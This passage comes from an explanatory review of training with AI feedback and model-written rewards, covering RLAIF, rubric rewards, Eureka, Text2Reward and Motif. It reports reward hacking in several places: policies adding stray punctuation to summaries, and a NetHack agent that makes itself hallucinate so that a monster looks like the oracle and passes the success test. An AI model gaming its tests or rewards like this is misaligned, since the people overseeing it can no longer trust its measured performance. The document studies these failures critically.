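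Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, which they call direct RLAIF. Here the language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the expected rating,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x),$$

where $P(i \mid y, x)$ is the probability that the labeler assigns to rating $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If it puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The program then rescales scores to lie between −1 and 1, which would turn 7.1 into about 0.36. A slightly better answer might move some probability from 7 to 8 and earn slightly more. Kwon and colleagues had suggested a graded reward of this kind in place of their yes/no answers.

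Direct scoring also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues used the small PaLM 2 XS as the labeler in this version to limit the computation needed to score every answer.

### What human raters preferred

People judged all the main results. Three raters ranked the answers in each of about 2,000 sets by quality, with no ties allowed. The baseline in the table is the same small model before reinforcement learning.

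| Comparison | Preferred by raters | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback over baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback over baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI over human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback over baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback over baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI over human feedback | 52% | 50% |
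| Summaries, small labeler: reward model over baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, small labeler: direct scoring over baseline | 74% | 65% |

AI and human feedback did about equally well on both tasks, and the small differences in the unadjusted rates are not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless instead of ranking it. They judged 88% of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. This is the only task on which AI feedback clearly did better. Bai and colleagues note that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would also be harmless. A high harmless rate is therefore weak evidence that the answers were useful.

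The last column matters a lot for summaries. Summaries from the AI-feedback policy averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and people often prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate how often raters would prefer the AI-feedback policy's summaries if the lengths were equal. The rate fell from 71% to 59%. Since 50% means no preference, more than half of the apparent improvement is associated with length. The correction is imperfect, as they acknowledge, and some of the longer summaries may have been better because they included more of the post. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither AI nor human feedback produced a meaningful improvement after the correction.

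The correction lowers the figure for human feedback from 73% to 61%, the same drop as for AI feedback. The claim that AI labels can replace human labels is therefore better supported than the claim that training on either kind of label makes the summaries much better.

Two other steps in the evaluation slightly favor the trained policies. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy from four candidates, using a language model's comparisons and their own reading of a dozen examples. The policies had also learned to add stray periods and spaces to the ends of summaries, possibly a mild case of reward hacking, and the researchers removed these before raters saw the summaries. They took both steps for the AI-feedback and human-feedback policies alike, so the comparison between those two remains fair.

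### Small labelers, examples and mixed labels

PaLM 2 XS agreed with human choices on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, while PaLM 2 L agreed on 78.0%. Surprisingly, raters preferred the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels to the baseline 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's. The difference between the policies is not significant, but the p-value was 0.07, so the result doesn't show that the size of the labeler is unimportant.

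Direct scoring did even better, at 74%. This result is best compared with the 68%, because both used the small labeler. Raters who saw the two side by side preferred direct scoring 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a reward model loses some of the labeler's information, and that the reward model then goes out of date. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

For helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time. The labeler was the same model as the policy before this training, so the model could evidently recognize better answers than the ones it usually wrote. This supports the assumption in Leike and colleagues' agenda that evaluating is often easier than producing.

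Lee and colleagues tested the AI labeler only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident, and those are presumably easier. This may be why PaLM 2 L's 78.0% is higher than the estimated 73–77% agreement between human annotators on the same dataset.

Adding examples to the prompt didn't help with summaries, where agreement fell from 77.4% without examples to 69.8% with eight. In the negotiation experiments, explained examples helped the most, because "stubborn" had a specific meaning that the prompt had to convey. A language model already has a fairly good idea of what most people want from a summary, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the examples distracted it. It would know less about what a user with unusual tastes wants, but the raters here were not judging for any particular user.

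For summaries, Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training a reward model on both human and AI labels, even though people and language models might be expected to make different mistakes. Raters preferred the policy trained with mixed labels to the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, and had no significant preference between the two policies. The experiment tried only one way of mixing. Lee and colleagues propose training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, or using far more AI labels than human ones. The second option is affordable, since they estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices. On this evidence, AI labels are worth using because they are cheaper, not because they contribute something human labels lack.

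### More preferred but less often satisfactory

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found a case where two human ratings of the same model moved in opposite directions. The team, at Tencent, used ChatGPT to label answers for a Chinese–English model with 13 billion parameters. About 20 annotators, who did not know which version had written which answer, compared pairs of answers to 240 prompts and also marked each answer as satisfactory or not.

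Midway through training, the annotators preferred the trained model to the starting model, with a win ratio of 58.13%, but the share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.92% to 58.33%. By itself, that drop from 151 answers to 140 could be chance. But the share fell further, to 54.58%, late in training, and the model's average on four standard tests of knowledge, math and coding dropped from 47.26 to 39.42 after 360 training steps.

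Most of the wins came from answers that were already fine and had become more detailed or better organized. The added detail also introduced new errors. One prompt asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gave the line, but the trained model recited a much longer passage and added an inaccurate interpretation of the poem, so the annotators marked its answer unsatisfactory.

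ChatGPT's labels explain a good part of this. They matched human judgment on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for math and 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. A reward model trained on such labels can learn a lot about style but little about correctness. Li and colleagues therefore gave ChatGPT the correct answer to each math or multiple-choice problem and had it check the final answers before comparing the reasoning. Label accuracy rose to 80% for math and 82% for multiple choice. With these labels and some extra training on harmful prompts, the share of satisfactory answers rose to 65.00%, and the model still won 56.87% of comparisons against its starting point. This method requires known correct answers, so it can't help with most of what people ask a chatbot.

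The raters in Lee and colleagues' study only compared summaries and helpful answers, so their preferences could hide a similar problem. In one small example from the paper, a post describes buying a used computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, but the AI-feedback policy's summary gives the computer's price as 7,000. The paper presents this summary as better than the baseline's, which leaves out the price. In a blind check of 70 summaries, raters found no significant difference between AI and human feedback in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so any such problem probably affects both.

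### How a rubric becomes a reward

A judge that is asked for an overall impression may give too much weight to style. One remedy is to tell it what a good answer must contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, because experts would have been too expensive. Given the question and a reference answer, the language model listed criteria that a judge could check one at a time and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common error to avoid).

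The judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. With $k$ criteria, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met when the answer avoids the error. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

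One of their sample questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. Consider two possible answers. The first works through the formula properly and recommends the full 780. The second recommends about 150 and explains why in one sentence, but shows no calculation. With a fairly lenient judge, the scores might be:

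| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
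| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

So the dangerous answer gets a slightly higher reward, even though every criterion is sensible. In full, the step-by-step criterion also mentions the adjusted dose, and the base-deficit criterion mentions cautious treatment. A stricter judge who insisted on those details would fail the first answer on both criteria, reducing its reward to 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but it still depends on how strictly the judge reads each criterion and how the criteria are weighted.

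Gunjal and colleagues also tried a method without fixed weights. The judge receives the whole rubric, with the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat one fatal error as outweighing four correct details, but it's harder to see where the rating came from.

### Gains on benchmarks

To test these rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. They mainly compared these rewards with 1-to-10 ratings that the same judge gave without a rubric, much as in direct RLAIF.

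The single-rating method worked best, beating rubric-free rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the 7% doesn't depend on a language model's judgments. HealthBench has human-written criteria, but GPT-4o-mini decided whether answers met them, and it also supplied the rewards during training. If GPT-4o-mini accepts vague answers too readily, the policy could have learned to write vaguely and still scored well on the test. The 31% is good evidence that the policy learned to score well with this judge, but weaker evidence that a physician would prefer its answers.

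A follow-up on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, apparently graded in the same way, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training on ratings made without a rubric or reference answer led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%. Rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%. So a reference answer alone gives a large part of the improvement, and turning it into a rubric adds about four points. The weakest rubric method beats the judge with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues call the difference significant.

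A policy trained with rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, about the same as one trained with rubrics written by a language model that had seen a reference answer. The importance labels didn't matter much. In another set of runs, the policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the labels, and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because it's hard for a language model to anticipate which mistakes a policy will make.

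Checklists can also guide the labeling of response pairs for preference training, instead of providing the reward directly. Gunjal and colleagues cite several projects that use them this way, including *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025).

### Using the rubric for more than a score

The two bicarbonate answers show another limitation of adding up criteria. They need opposite corrections, but their total rewards are nearly the same and don't show which correction each needs. GRPO would therefore reinforce or discourage both answers almost equally. In the October preprint *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to preserve the information about what to correct by sorting the criteria from many questions into six shared skills, such as explaining causes or assessing evidence.

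Before each update, the policy writes four trial answers to each question. The program estimates the policy's weakest skill from the judge's scores on these answers and on earlier questions. If the trial answers rarely meet the criteria for that skill, the program steers half of the eight training answers toward it by raising the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt describes the skill. It then reweights the answers so that the policy learns to respond to the original question without this steering. The update also gives extra credit for differences in the weak skill, unless that credit would reverse the order of two answers that rank the same way on the weak skill and the overall score.

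Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 2,460 science questions. One language model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the rewards and another, Gemma-4-31B, graded the open-ended benchmarks. Using separate models is better than using one for both tasks, although the two may share some preferences.

| Benchmark | Who judged | Before training | RL without rubrics | Plain rubric reward | Rubric sorted into skills |
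|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Gemma-4-31B | 64.49 | 64.32 | 69.37 | 71.92 |
| SQAv2 | Gemma-4-31B | 81.44 | 83.12 | 84.02 | 85.84 |
| RubricHub | Gemma-4-31B | 50.82 | 52.36 | 54.93 | 55.01 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer key | 42.80 | 43.80 | 45.20 | 47.60 |

Training with plain rubric rewards improved the starting model on every test, which fits the earlier results. The benefit of sorting criteria into skills is less clear. Sorting added around two points on three benchmarks and almost nothing on RubricHub, the source of the training questions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 2.4-point gain there is about five questions.

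The preprint's component tests are also a bit odd. On 128 development questions, the full method scored 55.40 and a plain rubric reward scored 54.31. Removing either the nudged answers or the extra credit lowered the full method's score to about 48.4, far below the plain rubric. The two parts may work only together, but such a large drop could also mean that results vary a lot between training runs. Fine-tuning on 606 example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored exactly the same on ResearchQA as the plain rubric reward.

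### Experts as judges of rubric training

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubrics to train a language model to write research plans. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the initial model's in 70.0% ± 5.3% of annotations. This is much more direct evidence of agreement with users than a benchmark score, because the experts could notice strengths and weaknesses that the rubrics didn't mention.

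The experts also checked the plans against the rubric and judged that the trained model satisfied 79.8% of the criteria, compared with 73.8% for the initial model. They tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, which may have hidden some of the improvement. But a model whose plans are only slightly better on most questions can still win most of the comparisons. The 70% preference is therefore evidence that experts usually noticed an improvement, but it doesn't measure how large the improvement was. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3-30B, the judge they used in training, was not very good at rewarding cost efficiency.

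## Rewards for robots and game agents: model-written code and model preferences

A chatbot's answer needs only one reward, which a judge can supply in a single call. Robots and game characters act many times in each episode, and training usually rewards every step. One standard agent for the computer game NetHack trains for a billion steps, far too many to send to a large language model. Researchers instead have the model write reward code or label data, either before training or between training runs.

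### From an instruction to a reward

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 to turn plain English commands into rewards for simulated robots. The team, at Google DeepMind, split the translation into two prompts. With the first, GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the motion, with blanks for choices and numbers such as the height of the torso. With the second, it converts the description into code that sets the parameters of reward terms the engineers have already written. The reward at each moment is

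$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big),$$

where $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and $a$ is its action. Each $r_i$ measures the gap between some quantity and its target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. If the robot's body should be 0.5 meters off the ground and is at 0.3, a term with weight 2 that penalizes plain distance subtracts 0.4. GPT-4 chooses the targets and the weights.

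A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, starts to carry it out, and keeps replanning as the robot moves. Users can watch the result immediately and correct it. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got a robot dog to stand up and moonwalk. But no policy learns from the reward, so these experiments can't show what long training against it would do.

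The system solved 90% of 17 tasks, nine for the robot dog and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand. A baseline in which GPT-4 could only call ready-made skills, such as walking at a given speed, solved 50%. Yu and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's rewards with human-written ones. When they removed the first prompt, GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer often included the drawer being open but not the hand moving to the handle. Such a reward ranks the final outcomes correctly, but the robot may never get near the drawer.

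In *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a blog post about the same system, Yu and Xia (2023) explain why the engineers wrote the reward terms themselves. Writing a correct reward from scratch was still hard for language models, and a user would have to understand the code to correct it. Prewritten terms make the system less flexible. It can't easily handle rewards that change over time, or a request like "walk gracefully", which is hard to describe in words.

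### What a wrong weight does

Even with good terms, the weights can go wrong. Here is a reward for a humanoid robot that should run upright:

```python
def reward(speed, height):
    return 1.0 * speed + 5.0 * height
```

Suppose the robot can learn one of three behaviors. The last three columns give the reward for different weights on torso height:

| Behavior | Speed (m/s) | Torso height (m) | Weight 2 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
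|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 6.25 | **62.50** |
| Run upright | 4 | 1.15 | 6.30 | **9.75** | 61.50 |
| Run in a crouch | 5 | 0.85 | **6.70** | 9.25 | 47.50 |

With a weight of 2, training favors the crouch, because the extra speed is worth more than the lost height. With a weight of 50, the robot gets the most reward by not running, since running lowers its torso slightly. Any weight between about 3.3 and 40 works. But the designer would need to know what speeds and heights the robot can reach to work out that range in advance, and the usual way to find out is to train it.

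### Eureka's search through reward programs

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated this trial and error. The team, at Nvidia and three universities, let GPT-4 write the whole reward function, including the terms. For each task, the search works as follows:

1. A program gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
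2. The program trains a policy on each function that runs, and measures each policy with a separate task score.
3. It picks the reward function whose policy scored best and summarizes the training in text, listing the value of every reward term and the task score at regular intervals.
4. GPT-4 reads the function and the summary and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for a total of 400 reward functions. One search took less than a day on eight GPUs.

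The published example for a running humanoid shows how the summary helps. GPT-4 had written a reward with two terms, $e^{v}$ for forward speed $v$ and $e^{h}$ for torso height $h$. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. At 5 meters per second, the robot could have increased its total reward by dropping its torso from 1.2 to 0.8 meters if that made it even 0.01 meters per second faster. It stayed upright, so the poor weighting apparently did no harm in this case.

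In response to the imbalance in the summary, GPT-4 changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$, with a comment that this would balance them. The two terms are now similar in size, but the height term barely changes with height. The same crouch would increase the total reward if it added about 0.08 meters per second to the robot's speed. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell how much the rescaling contributed.

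Without the breakdown by reward term, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. The breakdown takes little effort to produce and gives GPT-4 information about why a reward failed.

### How good the results against human experts are

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with the tasks' original rewards, which reinforcement learning researchers had written. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks. In their breakdown, Eureka's rewards were better than or on par with the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties.

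The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the task score and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. A few tasks had extreme values (one reward for opening a cabinet drawer scored nearly 12), so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This is a reasonable way to keep a single task from dominating the average, but it also hides how far below 0 any failures went.

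The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka tried hundreds of reward functions and chose among them using the same score that decided the comparison. The human designers may have tried far fewer, and may have had goals besides that score.

In one experiment, the model's search started from human rewards. For a task with a kettle and a bucket, the human reward led to an 11% success rate, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward that an agent can learn from. That seems plausible, since even one weight is hard to guess.

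### The score behind the search

Eureka can choose among 400 reward functions only because a program can score the resulting policies, and someone has to write that program first. This is easy for a task like moving a block to a target, where the difficult part is finding a reward that guides the robot there. Eureka is very useful for such tasks, but it doesn't help much when what the user wants is hard to measure, as with the "versatile" negotiator, for which nobody had a good score.

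The task score for the humanoid, for example, is its forward speed, so a user who wants a robot to run safely would get the fastest runner the search could find. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tried replacing the score with a person's comments. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward function, and the person looked at the trained robot and gave a comment that replaced the automatic summary. In one round, the robot hopped forward on one foot, and the person asked for upright running. The final robot was slightly slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 students preferred it after seeing a video of each.

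This test used only one pair of videos, but it's the most relevant result in the paper for users' objectives. Although the search succeeded as measured by the task score, people preferred the result obtained from a few comments.

The comments also took some expertise, although Ma and colleagues kept them colloquial so that they would require no special knowledge. One comment asked GPT-4 to restore a penalty for crouching that it had added earlier and then dropped. Someone who only watches videos could complain about the crouching but wouldn't know that a penalty had disappeared.

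### Comments that explain the goal and comments that help learning

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) made such comments part of the method. GPT-4 writes a reward function from an instruction and a short Python description of the environment, sometimes with one expert-written reward for a similar task as an example. After a policy is trained on this reward, the user watches a video of it and comments, and GPT-4 revises the reward in response. Even without comments, the rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. According to *DrS* (2024), which presents a different way of learning rewards, this approach requires a pool of example rewards and access to the task's source code.

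Two tests show that comments can serve different purposes. In the first, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot called Ant lie down. The robot ended up on its back, and a comment that its torso should be the other way up fixed this. The instruction had been ambiguous, so the comment added information about what the user wanted.

In the second test, a robot arm had to put one cube on another and let go. It stacked the cube but kept holding it. The published reward function gave about 3 points per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for a finished stack, so it ranked the two outcomes correctly. But letting go while the cube was still moving cut the reward to about 1 point, which probably discouraged the robot from releasing it. The first comment was that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 added a penalty for holding on once the cube was in place. After a second comment,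 the success rate came close to 100% in the runs where GPT-4 had started from an example. Runs with a poorer first draft improved less.

The second comment, "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably", came from someone who knows reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, in the role of general users. The result shows that GPT-4 can use good comments, but it is unclear how often ordinary users would write them. In both projects, people gave comments instead of choosing between candidates, though the 20 students did choose between robots after training had ended.

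### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

Some errors in reward code are easy to catch. Xie and colleagues found errors in 13% of 100 functions that GPT-4 wrote without an example and in 10% of 100 that it wrote with one. Most of the faulty functions used a property of the wrong object or one that didn't exist. Running the code and returning the error message to GPT-4 reduced the error rate to nearly zero.

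A function that runs can still reward the wrong thing. In an example that Ma and colleagues present as a targeted improvement, GPT-4 added a penalty to keep a robot hand from spinning an object too fast. For a rotation speed $\omega$ above 5, the penalty is

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)},$$

and below 5 it is zero. Just above the threshold the penalty is almost 1. At 5.5 it is 0.007, and at 6 it has practically vanished. So the hand loses most for spinning slightly too fast and almost nothing for spinning much too fast, although GPT-4 described the term as a penalty for large speeds. The task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 anyway, so the search had no reason to reject it.

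Because the reward is readable code, anyone who can program can find this mistake with a calculator. But a reader who trusts the variable names and comments will miss it, and a user who can't program won't be able to find it.

Missing terms are even harder to judge. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 left out the term for how far a door had moved, and the robot learned poorly. In another door-opening reward, GPT-4 left out the last stage, holding the door steady, and the robot learned faster than with the expert's reward. That is an improvement only if the user doesn't need the door to be held steady.

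### Motif and the game of NetHack

In some environments, such as the game NetHack, it is hard to say which measurements a reward program should use. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon with hundreds of kinds of monsters, and progress depends on many small decisions. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare events in the game rather than write code.

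The game shows a short text message on 10–20% of its screens, for example when a door opens or the player kills a monster. Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, saw pairs of these messages and picked the better one or neither. A small network then learned a score $r_\phi$ for each message from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent's reward for a message $m$ is

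$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m) / N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which are mostly noise from an imperfect labeler. The division makes repetition less profitable. If $\beta$ were 1, a message worth 3 points would earn 3 the first time, 1.5 the second and 1 the third, so the agent gains little from opening the same door all day.

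Agents trained only on this reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself. They killed more monsters and lived longer, while the score-trained agents rushed down into the dungeon before they were strong enough. This is probably because Llama 2's choices reward events like an opening door, which come well before any points. Good reward code helps robots in the same way. The game score still had an indirect effect, because the messages for labeling came from games played by agents trained on it.

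The prompt also influenced the agents' behavior. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer gold, the agent collected 106% more than with a prompt that contained no information about the game. A preference for combat led to 150% more kills, but a preference for going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 for reaching the oracle, and Klissarov and colleagues added Motif's reward to this. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations, but this agent succeeded in about 30% of games. When the researchers looked at the games, however, they found that it almost never left the first level.

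The agent had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The environment's success test checked only what the nearby character looked like, so the agent received the full 50 points.

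Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that work well separately produce unwanted behavior together. The flaw was in the environment's human-written success test, not in Llama 2's preferences. An agent trained on the success test alone never found the trick because it didn't survive long enough or learn enough. Adding the language model's reward made the agent competent enough to find it. So checking a language model's reward in isolation isn't enough if training will combine it with another reward.

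One remedy is to change the test so that success during hallucination doesn't count. The agent still did well in that version, though it succeeded less often. Klissarov and colleagues also found that a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down to look for the real oracle. This is hardly reassuring, because nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which one would produce the trick. On the game-score task, the same rewording made no significant difference.

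### Rewards from images

Motif depends on the game's text messages, and reward code depends on a simulator that reports the position of every object. When only camera images are available, *vision-language models*, which accept images as well as text, can judge those instead. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) trains a reward network from a model's comparisons of two images. The model describes how well each image achieves the written goal, then uses its description to pick the better image. Motif collects all its labels before training starts, but RL-VLM-F continues labeling while the policy learns, so the reward network also learns from the new situations the policy reaches. That should reduce the problem of stale reward models described earlier, as long as the vision-language model judges the new images correctly.

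*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces comparisons with absolute ratings, which it presents as a more efficient use of the model's feedback. Unlike comparisons, ratings can mark both attempts as bad when both fail. The researchers tested the method on simulated control and navigation tasks and on a real robot arm.

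### After 2023

Models still have the same roles in reward design as they did in 2023. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes vision-language models in the same three roles of judge, labeler and code writer. Researchers are also still developing searches like Eureka's. For example, *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) uses a two-level framework of language models.

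The 2023 results are out of date because most of the code in Eureka and Text2Reward came from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models program far better. They would presumably make fewer errors that crash a program, and perhaps fewer like the backwards spin penalty. They would still need information about what the user wants, and even a faster search needs a score to guide it. The hierarchical rewards described earlier, with one part for the task and another for the user's preferences, are a sensible compromise for robots. They leave the measurable part to a person who can check it, but the hallucinated oracle is a reason to test the two parts together.

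## From what the user wants to what the judge is told

Before training starts, the user puts an objective into words, as a prompt, a rubric or a few explained examples, and the judge then interprets those words. In NetHack, a slight rewording of the prompt determined whether the agent looked for the real oracle or a hallucinated one. Labeling accuracy usually measures only how well the judge interprets the words, because experimenters write the prompt and the stand-in for the true reward from the same definition, as Kwon and colleagues did for "versatile".

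*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt *underspecified* when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. Its example is a travel assistant whose prompt sets a friendly tone and rules out bookings but doesn't mention visas. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) distinguishes such incomplete descriptions from cases where the model fails to understand what the user wants. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a failure by a judge. A contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the illegal term, and the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon.

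### One negotiation, two rewards

Suppose the new hire asks the judge to reward a negotiator who will "get a good deal but keep the relationship". Alice and Bob are dividing a book, a hat and three balls. The hat is worth 4 points to Alice and 5 to Bob, the book is worth 3 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and each ball is worth 1 to either of them.

One judge might decide that a good deal means more points than Bob, and that the relationship survives if the talks end in agreement. Another might decide that a good deal means at least half of the 10 possible points, and that the relationship survives only if Bob gets at least half of his. Here are four negotiations under both readings:

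| Outcome | Alice's points | Bob's points | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice insists and gets the hat, the book and a ball | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice gives up the hat and takes the book and two balls | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice gives up the hat and takes the book and all the balls | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If GRPO samples these four negotiations as a group, each approved one gets +1 and each rejected one gets −1. So although neither judge has made a mistake, the first trains Alice to repeat the hard bargain in the top row and the second trains her to avoid it.

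The two judges agree on the balanced trade and on the failed negotiation, which are probably the cases a user would think of when trying out a prompt. The new hire could test both judges on those two and be satisfied with either. Both readings may also omit constraints, for example that Alice shouldn't lie about how much she wants the hat. People rarely state such things because a human colleague would take them for granted.

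### What the judge adds by default

A judge has to return a score even if the prompt doesn't settle what it should be, so it relies on defaults learned in training. Yang and colleagues measured such defaults in models that write text. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt contained 10 of the requirements for its task, and the team checked whether the outputs also met the other 10.

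In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. The tests didn't include judges, but judges get the same kind of training and probably have similar strengths. A judge's defaults therefore help when the user wants what most people want, and words like "fair" or "polite" need little explanation. But tacit constraints are often conditional. "Don't press Bob if he says his job depends on this deal" matters in very few negotiations, and a judge may not apply it unless someone writes it down.

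A default can also reward something that only resembles what the user asked for. *APM* (2026) used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to score how well answers were personalized. When *APM* instructed the model writing the answers to sound as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, that model's score rose by 369%.

To fix this, they score answers on specific principles and assume that a user is equally likely to want each principle or its opposite. A score of 8 out of 10 for warmth counts as 8 for a user who wants warmth and 3 for one who wants the opposite, an average of 5.5. A model that ignores the user can't beat this average, however biased the judge is. This works well as a test, but in ordinary training most users may want the same thing, in which case a model can do well while ignoring the individual.

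Different judges have different defaults. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three models to judge whether chatbot responses agreed with the user inappropriately. One found this in 42.1% of responses, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30.6%. Cohen's kappa for pairs of judges was between 0.39 and 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All three found the same overall direction when they compared preferred with rejected responses. This is more reassuring for a study of averages than for training, where each policy update depends on individual labels.

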